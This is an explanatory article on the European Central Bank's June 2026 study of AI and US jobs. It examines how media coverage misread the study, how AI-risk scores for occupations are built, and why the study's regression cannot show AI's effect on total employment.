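# The European Central Bank's June 2026 study of AI and US jobs

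## What the ECB published and the ideas needed to read it

On 22 June 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, published a study of how artificial intelligence has affected jobs and pay in the United States since 2019. Two ECB economists, Isabella Moder and Til Pommer, wrote it as a "box" in Issue 4/2026 of the bank's Economic Bulletin. A box is a short, signed staff analysis of a single question, and it carries less weight than the bank's forecasts or decisions.

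Moder and Pommer (2026), in *AI and the US labour market*, grouped American occupations by how likely AI is to replace workers rather than help them, and tracked the number of jobs in each group from 2019 to 2025. The number of jobs in high-risk occupations grew about 15 percentage points less than in low-risk ones, while wage growth did not differ significantly between the two groups. Moder and Pommer were much more cautious about AI's effect on the total number of jobs in the economy (aggregate employment), which they describe as "muted so far" at the start of the paper and "inconclusive" after presenting their own results.

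A "muted" effect is a small one, while an "inconclusive" finding leaves open whether the effect is small, large or absent. Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from treating an inconclusive finding as if it showed a small effect or none.

### Why a euro-area bank studied the United States

Moder and Pommer chose the United States because they expected the effects of AI to appear there first. Some of the most advanced early users of AI are American firms, and the American labour market is relatively flexible. Where employers can hire and dismiss people easily, employment changes sooner when they need more or fewer workers.

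Three months before the study, Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, noted in *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) that most research on AI and jobs deals with the United States, because firms there supply the richest evidence of what happens when a business uses AI. By the ECB's approximate measures, digital investment made up about 27% of all investment in the United States in 2025, compared with 13% in the euro area. The share of European employees using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, but most of this use is light. In an ECB survey of 5,000 firms, two-thirds reported that their staff use AI, but only 7% reported using it significantly.

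The bank's own evidence on European jobs, as Lane described it in March, was mixed. Very large companies told ECB staff that streamlining work with AI was one of the main reasons for their weak hiring plans. Statistical analysis of a broader survey of firms found that AI use had made no difference to employment, and that the heaviest users had added staff, mainly where they used AI for research and development. Lane called this evidence "inconclusive" too. In both places, the word probably means that the ECB had evidence but the findings conflicted.

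A central bank's job is to keep inflation in check, and Lane explained how AI's effect on workers can influence inflation. If people expect AI to make them richer, they may start spending before the extra output exists, which pushes prices up. If they fear for their jobs, they may save more, which could lower the interest rate that balances saving and investment. Lane also suggested that in a recession, firms that can replace workers with AI might cut staff more deeply than in past downturns.

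Lane warned that US evidence "cannot be directly transposed" to Europe because investment is lower and deployment slower there, and added that workers in some member states move between jobs more slowly. By the autumn, Lane was nonetheless telling a US audience that AI adoption was "reshaping the euro area economy", according to Europe Data's *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane* (2026).

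### One study, several headlines

The ECB (2026) had already used the word "reshaping" in June, when it wrote in the abstract of the box on its website that the adoption of AI "is reshaping the US labour market", with some occupations losing ground to others. On the same day, Koranyi's Reuters article, *AI boom's US employment, wage impact muted so far, ECB study finds*, led with the small overall effect. Both are fair to the text, because the abstract concerns the mix of jobs and the Reuters headline concerns the total.

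A day later, the technology site Tech.co went further, reporting "no noticeable impact on jobs or wages due to AI" since 2019 in the summary line of *AI Boom Hasn't Altered Labor Force or Wages* (2026). The article covers the same box by Moder and Pommer, although a reader who saw it next to an article about AI reshaping the job market could reasonably take them for two reports with opposite findings. A few paragraphs below the summary line, Tech.co even quotes the 15-point gap that the line seems to rule out. The line is defensible only if "jobs" means the total number of jobs, and even then "no noticeable impact" is firmer than anything Moder and Pommer concluded.

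The phrase "mass unemployment" has a similar history. It appears in neither the box nor the ECB's abstract, but was introduced by Tech.co, which wrote that fears of mass unemployment were "so far largely unfounded". That may well be true, but this study could not have established it, because Moder and Pommer used counts of jobs by occupation, which don't include people who are out of work. For unemployment, a footnote cites separate research by Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic, who found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. Moder and Pommer comment that this "could also point to" jobs shifting from one part of the labour market to another.

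The coverage also contained smaller errors. Koranyi wrote of jobs moving out of "the most vulnerable sectors", and Tech.co repeated it. The box is about occupations, not sectors. A sector is an industry, such as banking or retail, while an occupation is a kind of work, such as bookkeeping, which people do in many industries. Moder and Pommer removed the effects of industry-wide changes so that a factory job lost to offshoring would not count as a job lost to AI. Koranyi also paraphrased the wage result as "no major income effects", and by the next day Tech.co had wrongly presented those four words as a quotation from the study. The finding was about hourly wages, which are only one part of income.

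The trade publication Central Banking ran perhaps the most ambiguous headline of all, *Number of US jobs at risk of AI substitution is falling*. Employment had fallen in the occupations that Moder and Pommer rated as high-risk, while the ratings had not changed. The headline could therefore be misread as good news, that AI now threatens fewer people. By the same measure, the number of jobs at risk would also fall if every graphic designer in the country lost their job.

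### Fewer jobs in an occupation, fewer jobs in total, more people out of work

Most of these misreadings come from confusing three quantities that can move separately: the number of jobs in a particular occupation, which is what Moder and Pommer compared; total employment; and the unemployment rate, which is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job.

An example with invented numbers shows how they can differ. In an economy, 1,000 people are working or looking for work. Of these, 960 have jobs, including 100 as designers, and 40 are unemployed, so the unemployment rate is 4%. Then AI arrives and employers need less design work from people.

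| What happens | Design jobs | Jobs in total | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 960 | 4.0% |
| 20 designers lose their jobs and move into 20 new jobs in other occupations | 80 | 960 | 4.0% |
| 20 designers lose their jobs, look for work and find none | 80 | 940 | 6.0% |
| 20 designers lose their jobs and stop looking, for example by retiring early | 80 | 940 | 4.1% |
| No designer loses a job, but 20 graduates who would have found design work find nothing | 100 | 960 | 5.9% |

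The occupation shrinks by the same amount in all three cases where designers lose their jobs. Total employment and unemployment depend on what the 20 people do next, which a study of occupations does not track. The early retirement case shows why the unemployment rate alone can mislead. Twenty jobs have gone, but the rate has barely moved because people who are not looking for work do not count as unemployed. In the graduates' case, unemployment jumps although nobody has lost a job and no occupation has shrunk.

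Displacement means that people lose work because a machine takes over their tasks. Reallocation means that the mix of jobs shifts from some occupations to others, whether or not the total changes. The designers who move into new jobs go through both. But reallocation describes the mix of jobs, so it can happen without anyone changing occupation. For example, firms might not replace graphic designers who retire, while more school-leavers become electricians. The mix can change even when every occupation is growing, as long as some grow faster than others.

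Moder and Pommer's main result is a difference in employment growth between high-risk and low-risk jobs, which doesn't determine how total employment changed. Suppose the two groups start out equal in size. If high-risk jobs shrink by 5% and low-risk jobs grow by 10%, the gap is 15 percentage points and total employment rises by 2.5%. If high-risk jobs grow by 5% and low-risk jobs by 20%, the gap is the same but total employment rises by 12.5%. If high-risk jobs shrink by 20% and low-risk jobs by 5%, the gap is again the same but total employment falls by 12.5%. So "inconclusive" is the right word for what such a comparison can show about aggregate employment, whatever the size of the gap.

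Knowing the actual total would not settle it either, because the effect of AI is the difference between that total and the one the economy would have reached without AI, which nobody can observe. Moder and Pommer also mention that they looked at AI's effect on the firms that use it, and did not explicitly capture the jobs created by investment in developing and deploying AI.

### How the same technology can cut jobs and create them

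A technology that does people's work doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. To explain why, Moder and Pommer use a framework built by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) treats the production of anything as a range of tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which only people can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, but innovation can also create new tasks, or new versions of old ones, in which people have the advantage.

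Automation on its own affects employment in two opposite ways. It displaces the people who did the task, but it also lowers production costs. Customers can then buy more of the product or spend their savings on something else, and both create demand for people to do the tasks that machines still can't. This second force is the productivity effect. New tasks are a separate source of demand for labour. Moder and Pommer mention only displacement and productivity in their short summary, and conclude that the net effect on a country's employment depends on which is larger.

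Here is the arithmetic for a single firm. It employs 100 people, who produce 100 illustrations a week. AI then allows 80 people to do the work of 100, so each person now produces 1.25 illustrations instead of one. The number of people the firm needs is its output divided by 1.25:

- If it still sells 100 illustrations, it needs 80 people.
- If sales rise to 110, it needs 88.
- If sales rise to 125, it needs 100, as many as before.
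- If sales rise to 140, it needs 112.

The technology is the same in every line. The firm's employment falls, holds or rises depending on how much more people buy. Employment stays level when output rises by 25%, not the 20% one might guess.

Whether customers would buy that many more illustrations depends on the price. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost, each illustration used to sell for $1, and the firm passes on the whole saving. The price drops to 80 cents, so 125 illustrations cost $100, the same amount customers spent before. In this simple case, the firm keeps all its staff if customers spend the same amount on illustrations, grows if they spend more, and shrinks if they spend less. Spending could rise or fall depending on the product. Customers might use cheaper illustrations in many places that previously had none, but a company that needs its payroll run once a month won't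 buy extra runs because the price has fallen.

Realistic complications mostly make the test harder to pass. If wages are only half of the firm's costs, the same labour saving cuts the price by just 10%, to 90 cents. The firm still has to sell 125 illustrations to keep everyone on, so customers would have to spend $112.50. Paying for the AI, or keeping part of the saving as profit, also makes the test harder to pass.

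The money customers save can create jobs elsewhere, however. If they buy 110 illustrations at the 80-cent price, they spend $88 instead of $100, and the firm cuts its staff from 100 to 88. If they spend the remaining $12 on restaurant meals, and a dollar spent there pays for as much labour as a dollar spent on illustrations once did, restaurants hire 12 people and total employment returns to 100. Someone who looks only at the total would correctly see no impact, while someone who compares illustrators with cooks would correctly see a widening gap.

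That result depends on assumptions that may not hold. Customers have to spend the $12 instead of saving it. The restaurants have to be within reach of the 12 illustrators and offer work they can do and are willing to do. Otherwise, other people have to fill the jobs, in which case total employment recovers but the illustrators are still out of work. The recovery also takes time. The illustrators may lose their jobs this spring while the new jobs open up over several years, so a measurement taken in between would include the losses but miss some of the gains.

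Over longer periods, Acemoglu and Restrepo find a force that can bring the two kinds of innovation back into balance. As machines take over tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines. Automating the next task then saves a firm less money, and inventing new tasks for people becomes more attractive, so research shifts in that direction. In their model, this can keep automation and new tasks growing together indefinitely. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, every task is eventually automated. Even if balance is restored, inequality rises during the adjustment, because workers with different skills are not equally placed to take up the new tasks.

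The hopeful version assumes that people have the advantage in new tasks, at least for a while. This was a natural assumption in 2018, when automation usually meant a machine built for one job. It is less obvious for AI systems that can learn many kinds of office work, and much of the disagreement about AI and employment is over whether it still holds. If AI can learn new tasks about as quickly as firms can invent them, new tasks will offer workers little protection, and employment will depend more on the productivity effect. However, Lane noted that if some tasks or industries prove hard to automate, they would hold back the rest, and AI's effect on the whole economy would be much more limited.

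Displacement also tends to be concentrated in the occupations whose tasks AI can do, whereas the gains from cheaper production can appear almost anywhere. At the end of October 2026, Lane presented an ECB scenario with this pattern, in which output rises and the number of information technology jobs falls, as reported in EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026).

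## How occupations were scored for their risk of replacement by AI

Moder and Pommer sorted occupations into low, medium and high risk using an index that economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built in 2023 by adjusting an older one from 2021. The 2021 index measures AI exposure, which is how far the abilities a job needs overlap with what AI can do. The IMF economists reduced each occupation's exposure score according to its complementarity, which is how likely AI is to support its workers instead of replacing them. Moder and Pommer call the adjusted score "AI substitution risk".

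### Exposure: ten uses of AI and 52 abilities

*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) began with ten things that AI was getting better at. Five involve language or sound: reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognising pieces of instrumental music. The others are recognising images, answering questions about them, generating them, and playing strategy games and video games. The paper also uses 52 abilities, ranging from inductive reasoning to static strength, from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves.

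To link the two lists, Felten and colleagues surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about how closely each use of AI relates to each ability, and turned the answers into scores from 0 to 1. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, A, which can range from 0 to 10. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average over all 52 abilities:

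Exposure = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Here L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation and I is its importance, both from O*NET. In an invented example with only two abilities, reasoning has an exposure of 7 and manual dexterity has an exposure of 4. In an office job, L × I is 0.64 for reasoning and 0.04 for dexterity, so the job's exposure is (7 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 0.68, or about 6.8. In a workshop job, L × I is 0.16 for reasoning and 0.64 for dexterity, so the job's exposure is 4.6.

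Without dividing by the weights, surgeons would rank third in exposure and physicists fourth. Surgeons would rank that high largely because their work draws on so many different abilities. After the division, surgeons rank 387th and physicists 61st. The most exposed occupations are genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries, while dancers, fitness trainers and roofers are among the least exposed.

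Felten and colleagues stress that their score does not indicate whether AI will replace the people in an exposed occupation or help them. Actuaries, for example, have a high score, which is compatible with either outcome.

### Complementarity: reasons to keep a person in the job

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, tried to separate jobs where AI would work alone from jobs where it would work under supervision. They reasoned that the difference depends partly on things other than AI's abilities, such as how serious a mistake would be and whether society would accept a machine making the decision. They picked 11 such factors from the 57 "work contexts" in O*NET, added the amount of preparation a job requires, and grouped the 12 items into six components.

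| Component | Items | Why a high score might protect workers |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | People may prefer to deal with a person |
| Responsibility | For the results of others' work; for others' health and safety | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors; working close to other people | AI would need costly machinery |
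| Criticality | Consequences of errors; freedom and frequency of decisions | Mistakes call for human oversight |
| Routine | Low automation so far; unstructured work | The work is hard to reduce to rules |
| Skills | Education, training and experience required | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

Each item has a score of up to 100. Averaging the items within each component, then averaging the six components and dividing by 100, gives the occupation's complementarity, θ (theta). The lowest value, θmin, is 0.31, for hand cutters and trimmers. The median is 0.58 and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The adjustment is then:

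Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Hand cutters keep their full exposure score, an occupation with the median θ loses 27% of it, and oral surgeons lose 47%.

Moder and Pommer illustrate this with a computer programmer and a computer science teacher, who have the same exposure. The teacher's risk is lower because AI is more complementary to teaching. Their paper gives no numbers, but Statistics Canada applied the IMF method in *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) and published average scores for groups of occupations. Some of those scores appear below. The figures in the last column, which are used later, are halfway between exposure and adjusted exposure.

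| Occupational group (Canada, 2021) | Exposure | θ | Adjusted exposure | With half the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information systems professionals | 6.59 | 0.55 | 5.25 | 5.92 |
| Education professionals | 6.48 | 0.68 | 4.35 | 5.41 |
| Industrial, electrical and construction trades | 5.57 | 0.64 | 3.95 | 4.76 |
| Assemblers and labourers in manufacturing and utilities | 5.57 | 0.52 | 4.62 | 5.09 |
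| All employees | 6.10 | 0.60 | 4.57 | 5.33 |

The Canadian scores use a later edition of O*NET and imply a θmin of about 0.35. For computer professionals, a group that includes programmers, the calculation is 6.59 × (1 − (0.55 − 0.35)) = 6.59 × 0.80 = 5.27. For education professionals, it is 6.48 × (1 − (0.68 − 0.35)) = 6.48 × 0.67 = 4.34. These results differ slightly from the table because of rounding. The two groups' scores are within 2% of each other before the adjustment, but afterward the score for education professionals is about 17% lower.

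The ECB study classes both electricians and high school teachers as low-risk. Electricians are low-risk mainly because AI overlaps little with the abilities they use. AI overlaps heavily with the abilities teachers use, and teachers count as low-risk only because Pizzinelli and colleagues expect people to stay in charge of classrooms. With only average complementarity, the electrical and construction trades would have an adjusted exposure of about 4.2, still well below the average of 4.57, but education professionals would be above average at about 4.9.

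The factory workers in the table have about as little exposure to AI as electricians, yet their adjusted score is above average and higher than that of teachers, because little in their working conditions counts as complementary to AI. The adjustment can outweigh low exposure because exposure varies less than the adjustment does. Among the 28 Canadian groups, the most exposed scores 24% higher than the least exposed, whereas the share of exposure left after the adjustment is 36% higher for the least complementary group than for the most complementary one. Pizzinelli and colleagues similarly found that manual jobs make up about 3% of employment in the more exposed half of occupations, but 19% in the half with the higher adjusted scores. Moder and Pommer mention warehouse order picking as a high-risk job. A "high-risk" group formed this way probably includes some people whose work AI, as opposed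 to robots, can hardly do.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Exposure and complementarity both rank occupations against each other, and Pizzinelli and colleagues warn against using them to count how many workers AI threatens. Some occupations will come top of any ranking, so there would be a high-risk group even if AI could replace nobody.

The ranking also reflects choices that other economists might have made differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues selected the work contexts by their own judgement, and giving the six components equal weight has odd results. The training a job requires makes up a sixth of θ, while the consequences of errors, one of three items in its component, make up an eighteenth. To test how much such choices matter, they left out one component at a time and checked how θ correlated with exposure. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together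 perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one always falls as the other rises.) With all six components the correlation is 0.17. Without skills it is −0.21, so more exposed occupations tend to look less complementary, and the ranking of professionals changes most. Counting skills as protection is fairly speculative, since it assumes that occupations with long training can add AI to the curriculum. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that this mostly helps future workers, and that people who can't use AI may lose out even in a complementary occupation.

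Another concern is that the routine component lowers θ for jobs that are already highly automated, so occupations that older software was shrinking before 2019 will tend to score as high-risk for AI too.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that the exposure scores already existed when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody could have tailored them to fit what happened to jobs afterwards. Pizzinelli and colleagues added complementarity nearly a year after the release, but they calculated it from job descriptions, not employment figures.

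The age of the scores is also their main weakness. Felten and colleagues designed their index for "narrow" AI, meaning software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions, and set aside "general" AI that can think and act on its own, which they described in 2021 as not yet existing. Pizzinelli and colleagues expected complementarity to offer less protection as AI became more accurate and people came to trust it. They included a weight, w, to represent this:

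Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − θmin))

Setting w to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the protection from complementarity. The last column of the table shows the scores when w is 0.5. Education professionals move from below-average risk to slightly above average, while the electrical trades stay far below average. The low-risk rating of teachers, much more than that of electricians, therefore depends on an assumption about institutions and trust that could change within a few years.

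Since then, AI has advanced well beyond the ten separate uses on the 2021 list. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling every few months. The tasks are mostly in software, so they are most relevant to programmers, who already score as poorly protected on the index. Models that fail half the time also still need supervision where errors are dangerous. Still, a w of 1 is harder to defend for office work in late 2026 than it was in 2023. This matters less for the ECB's results, which stop in 2025, than for anyone using the same scores to judge which jobs are at risk today.

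### Rating tasks and recording use

Many other studies start from tasks instead of abilities. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, a team that included OpenAI researchers, asked in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) whether access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half. People rated the tasks, and so did OpenAI's model GPT-4, whose ratings later researchers often use. A task counts as E1 if the language model alone would save that much time, and as E2 if it would take additional software. Researchers then combine the two in one of three ways, which *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) sets out:

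- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- γ = E1 + E2

If three of an occupation's ten tasks are E1 and four are E2, and all tasks count equally, then α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.7. An occupation's score can therefore depend heavily on which measure is used. Graphic designers, one of the ECB's examples of a high-risk occupation, have an α of zero because GPT-4 classified their tasks as exposed only with additional software.

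Like Felten's index, the ratings cover both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, since halving the time a task takes could lead an employer to halve its staff or double its output. They are also judgements about what is possible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that β "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI". According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), GPT-4 assigned the ratings without evidence about actual workplaces. The most widely used ratings date from 2023 and have not kept up with the technology, but *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) finds that research meant to inform policy still relies on them.

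For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with its AI model, Claude, to O*NET's list of tasks to show where people use Claude and for what. Massenkoff and McCrory used these data to calculate an "observed exposure" score for each occupation. An outside chart of the scores, also titled *Anthropic Economic Index*, shows computer programmers with the highest score, 74.5%, and 411 of the 756 occupations at zero.

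An occupation can score zero because AI is no use in it, or because its workers have not adopted AI or use a different product. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes use, which shows what workers are doing with AI, from theoretical exposure, which shows what they could be doing. Records from one company's product also change when its customers change. If many accountants signed up for Claude next month, accountancy's score would rise even if the model and the work stayed the same. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) examines this problem across ten measures drawn from AI platforms.

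### How far the measures agree

The theoretical measures agree closely. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a correlation of 0.86 between Felten's exposure scores and the GPT-4 ratings across 773 occupations. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Eloundou ratings and the International Labour Organization's task-based scores.

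Felten's scores and the GPT-4 ratings may agree largely because both measure whether a job is brain work, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks. Rai compared them with a simple index of how much each occupation relies on cognitive abilities, and found correlations of 0.85 for Felten's scores and 0.70 for the GPT-4 ratings. A third measure, which Webb built in 2020 by comparing the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks, has almost no correlation with Felten's scores or the GPT-4 ratings. Pizzinelli and colleagues had reported a positive association between Webb's measure and Felten's, but Rai found a correlation of just 0.03. Rai did not test whether the patent measure is any better at capturing exposure to AI, so the disagreement mostly shows that an occupation's score depends on the method used.

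Measures of actual use agree less well, even with each other. *Who Uses AI?* reports a correlation below 0.4 between records of chatbot conversations and surveys of workers. Anthropic's observed exposure score is not an independent check on the theoretical ratings, because Massenkoff and McCrory based it partly on such ratings. A systematic review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* found that different ways of measuring exposure often lead to contradictory conclusions.

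These figures all measure exposure before any adjustment for complementarity, so none of them describes the index in the ECB study. By Pizzinelli and colleagues' count, cognitive jobs make up 61% of employment in the more exposed half of occupations, but only 33% in the half with the higher adjusted scores. A high school teacher can therefore be "highly exposed" in one study and "low-risk" in another without contradiction. This difference matters when comparing the ECB's results with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll study uses the GPT-4 ratings and Anthropic's data.

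### Adding demand: OpenAI's jobs framework

All these measures leave out how much more of a product people would buy if AI made it cheaper. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which OpenAI published in April, tried to include this. It combines the Eloundou ratings with two judgements that Richmond obtained from OpenAI's own models. The first is whether law, personal relationships or physical work make a human necessary. The second is demand elasticity, which measures how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. An elasticity of −1.5 means they would buy 15% more.

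Richmond sorted 921 American occupations into four groups and compared their theoretical exposure with work-related use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025.

| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Exposure realised in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
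| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The group of occupations that could grow is more exposed to AI than the group likely to reorganise, so exposure alone would rank them in the wrong order by risk of replacement. Actual AI use is far below the theoretical level in every group, but the usage data cover only consumer accounts and exclude companies' use of AI through other products.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) places electricians under "less immediate change", much as the ECB study does. It puts teachers, whom the ECB study rates as low-risk, among the jobs likely to reorganise, where people remain necessary but employment may still fall. Richmond describes the groups as a map of where pressure may emerge, not a forecast of job losses, and calls the elasticities rough proxies. The classification of software developers suggests that this caution is justified.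 Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should point towards growth, but OpenAI's summary gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganise, a group Richmond defines by demand too weak to absorb productivity gains.

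## What the occupational statistics show about employment

Between 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and 2025, employment fell on average by more than 4% in the occupations that Moder and Pommer rated as high-risk and rose by 13% in the low-risk ones. The high-risk group's share of all US jobs fell from 35% to 33%, while the low-risk group's share rose from 23% to 25%. The medium-risk group's share was 42% in both years, so it grew about as fast as total employment.

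### Did the number of high-risk jobs fall?

Readers can use the shares to check the growth rates if they know the total number of jobs. The ECB box names only the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) as the source of its job counts, and BLS runs several surveys. The source is almost certainly Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers. BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes OEWS as the only comprehensive and regular source of both employment and wage rates by occupation. OEWS also provides the median hourly wages and detailed industry breakdown that the rest of the ECB analysis needs. The timing fits too, as BLS released the May 2025 estimates just over five weeks before the ECB published the box.

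OEWS counted 146.9 million jobs in 2019, according to BLS's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and 155.5 million in 2025, according to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Total employment therefore grew by 5.9%. If the total grows by g, a group whose share goes from 35% to 33% changes by:

33 × (1 + g) ÷ 35 − 1

With g at 0.059, the result is −0.2%. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

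| Risk group | Share, 2019 | Share, 2025 | Jobs, 2019 | Jobs, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 33% | 51.4 million | 51.3 million | −0.2% |
| Medium | 42% | 42% | 61.7 million | 65.3 million | +5.9% |
| Low | 23% | 25% | 33.8 million | 38.9 million | +15.1% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 146.9 million | 155.5 million | +5.9% |

By this calculation, high-risk employment hardly changed, whereas a 4% fall would mean about 2 million fewer jobs.

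Rounding explains only part of the difference. A published share of 35% could be anything from 34.5% to 35.5%, and 33% could be anything from 32.5% to 33.5%. If the share fell as much as possible, from 35.5% to 32.5%, the number of jobs fell by 3.1%, or 1.6 million, still short of the 4% fall. If the share fell as little as possible, from 34.5% to 33.5%, the number of jobs rose by 2.8%, or 1.4 million. The reported 13% growth in low-risk jobs is within the 10% to 20% range that rounding allows.

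More likely, Moder and Pommer, who call the figure an "average", averaged the growth rates of occupations without weighting them by size. Suppose a group consists of two occupations. One has 900,000 jobs and grows by 1%, to 909,000. The other has 100,000 jobs and shrinks by 9%, to 91,000. The average of the two growth rates is −4%, but the group still has a million jobs. If this is what happened, the average for high-risk occupations fell because small ones shrank, while the number of people in high-risk work stayed about the same.

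Alternatively, Moder and Pommer may have left out occupations they couldn't match between the two years. If the remaining occupations grew by less than about 4.9% in total, instead of 5.9%, rounding could explain the rest of the difference.

So "high-risk jobs stagnated while other jobs grew" is a safer summary than "high-risk jobs fell". Central Banking's headline about a falling number of jobs at risk followed the wording of the box, so it is also less well supported. The gap in growth between the groups is affected much less, at about 17 percentage points using the reported rates and about 15 using the rates in the table.

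### The regression

A gap between two groups of occupations could simply reflect the industries they are in. Moder and Pommer therefore ran a regression, which estimates how employment growth varies with risk among jobs in the same industry. They describe it in words. As an equation, it is roughly:

Growth(o,s,t) = α(t) + β(t) × Risk(o) + γ(s,t) + ε(o,s,t)

The terms are:

- Growth(o,s,t) is the percentage change in the number of jobs in occupation o and industry s between 2019 and year t.
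- α(t) is a constant, the starting level of growth to which the other terms add or subtract.
- Risk(o) is the occupation's AI substitution risk, which stays the same throughout.
- β(t) is the number of interest. It measures how much faster or slower employment grew for each step up in risk.
- γ(s,t) is the sector fixed effect, which captures how much better or worse industry s did than others. The industries are the three-digit subsectors of the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), such as hospitals or educational services.
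- ε(o,s,t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Moder and Pommer estimated the effect of risk separately for each year from 2020 to 2025, relative to 2019. They call this a difference-in-differences approach, which here means comparing the change in employment since 2019 in riskier occupations with the change in less risky ones.

A hypothetical example shows what sector fixed effects do. Suppose 1,000 people have high-risk jobs, 800 of them in factories and 200 in hospitals. Another 1,000 have low-risk jobs, 200 in factories and 800 in hospitals. Factories then cut every kind of job by 10%, and hospitals expand every kind by 10%. High-risk employment falls to 940 and low-risk employment rises to 1,060, a gap of 12 percentage points, although risk made no difference in either industry. A regression with sector fixed effects compares jobs only within each industry, so it estimates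 a gap of zero.

Moder and Pommer report a 15-point difference between high- and low-risk jobs in the same industry. The two groups' simple averages were about 17 points apart, so differences between industries seem to explain little of the gap. This comparison is rough because the regression may weight jobs differently.

The regression also limits the influence of extreme growth rates. If an industry employed 40 graphic designers in 2019 and 120 in 2025, the growth rate is 200%, though the industry added only 80 jobs. Moder and Pommer "winsorised" the top and bottom 1% of growth rates, replacing each with the value at the cut-off. They don't mention weighting by employment. Without weights, the 40 designers would count as much as 40,000 hospital nurses, and the 15 points would describe the typical combination of occupation and industry, not the typical job.

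They rescaled the results to show the difference between high and low risk, which suggests that risk entered the regression as a single number. If low, medium and high risk were coded as 0, 1 and 2, for example, the gap would be twice β, or 7.5 points per step. Such a regression assumes that the step from low to medium has the same effect as the step from medium to high. The employment shares are at least compatible with that, since the medium-risk group's growth of 5.9% lies between the other two groups', though somewhat closer to the high-risk group's.

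Moder and Pommer report that the gap widened over the period, and that the impact of AI "has accelerated since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022". The word "impact" implies that AI was the cause, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their framework "does not explicitly control for AI adoption". β(t) captures anything that affected high-risk occupations differently from low-risk ones in the same industry after 2019, and several things besides AI may have done so.

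The result also depends on how a study identifies the occupations at risk. Edlich and Slok (2026) also used a difference-in-differences design in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. But they measured exposure by recorded use of Claude, and they found no detectable effect on employment.

### Why the gap cannot give the effect on total employment

Even if AI caused the entire gap, its effect on total employment could have gone either way. Suppose that AI changed high-risk employment by h percentage points, and that the medium- and low-risk groups did 7.5 and 15 points better. With the 2019 shares as weights, the effect on total employment is:

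0.35 × h + 0.42 × (h + 7.5) + 0.23 × (h + 15) = h + 6.6

The regression cannot supply h, because a change that affects every job equally ends up in the constant, α(t). Here are three possibilities, all of which produce the same 15-point gap. The last column subtracts AI's effect from the actual growth of 5.9%:

| What AI did between 2019 and 2025 | Effect on high-risk jobs | Effect on medium-risk jobs | Effect on low-risk jobs | Effect on all jobs | Total growth without AI |
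|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only destroyed jobs | −15 points | −7.5 points | None | −8.4 points | 14.3% |
| Only shifted jobs between groups | −6.6 points | +0.9 points | +8.4 points | None | 5.9% |
| Only created jobs | None | +7.5 points | +15 points | +6.6 points | −0.7% |

In the first case, AI reduced employment by about 12 million jobs, and in the last it added almost 10 million. It's hard to believe that, without AI, employers would have found 12 million more workers in six years, or that employment would have shrunk. But these are judgements about the wider economy, and the regression provides no evidence for or against them.

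The middle case also shows why the gap is a poor measure of displacement. When a graphic designer retrains as an electrician, the gap widens both because high-risk employment falls and because low-risk employment rises. A comparison between groups normally relies on one of them being unaffected, but low-risk occupations may gain workers or customers because of AI's effect on high-risk ones.

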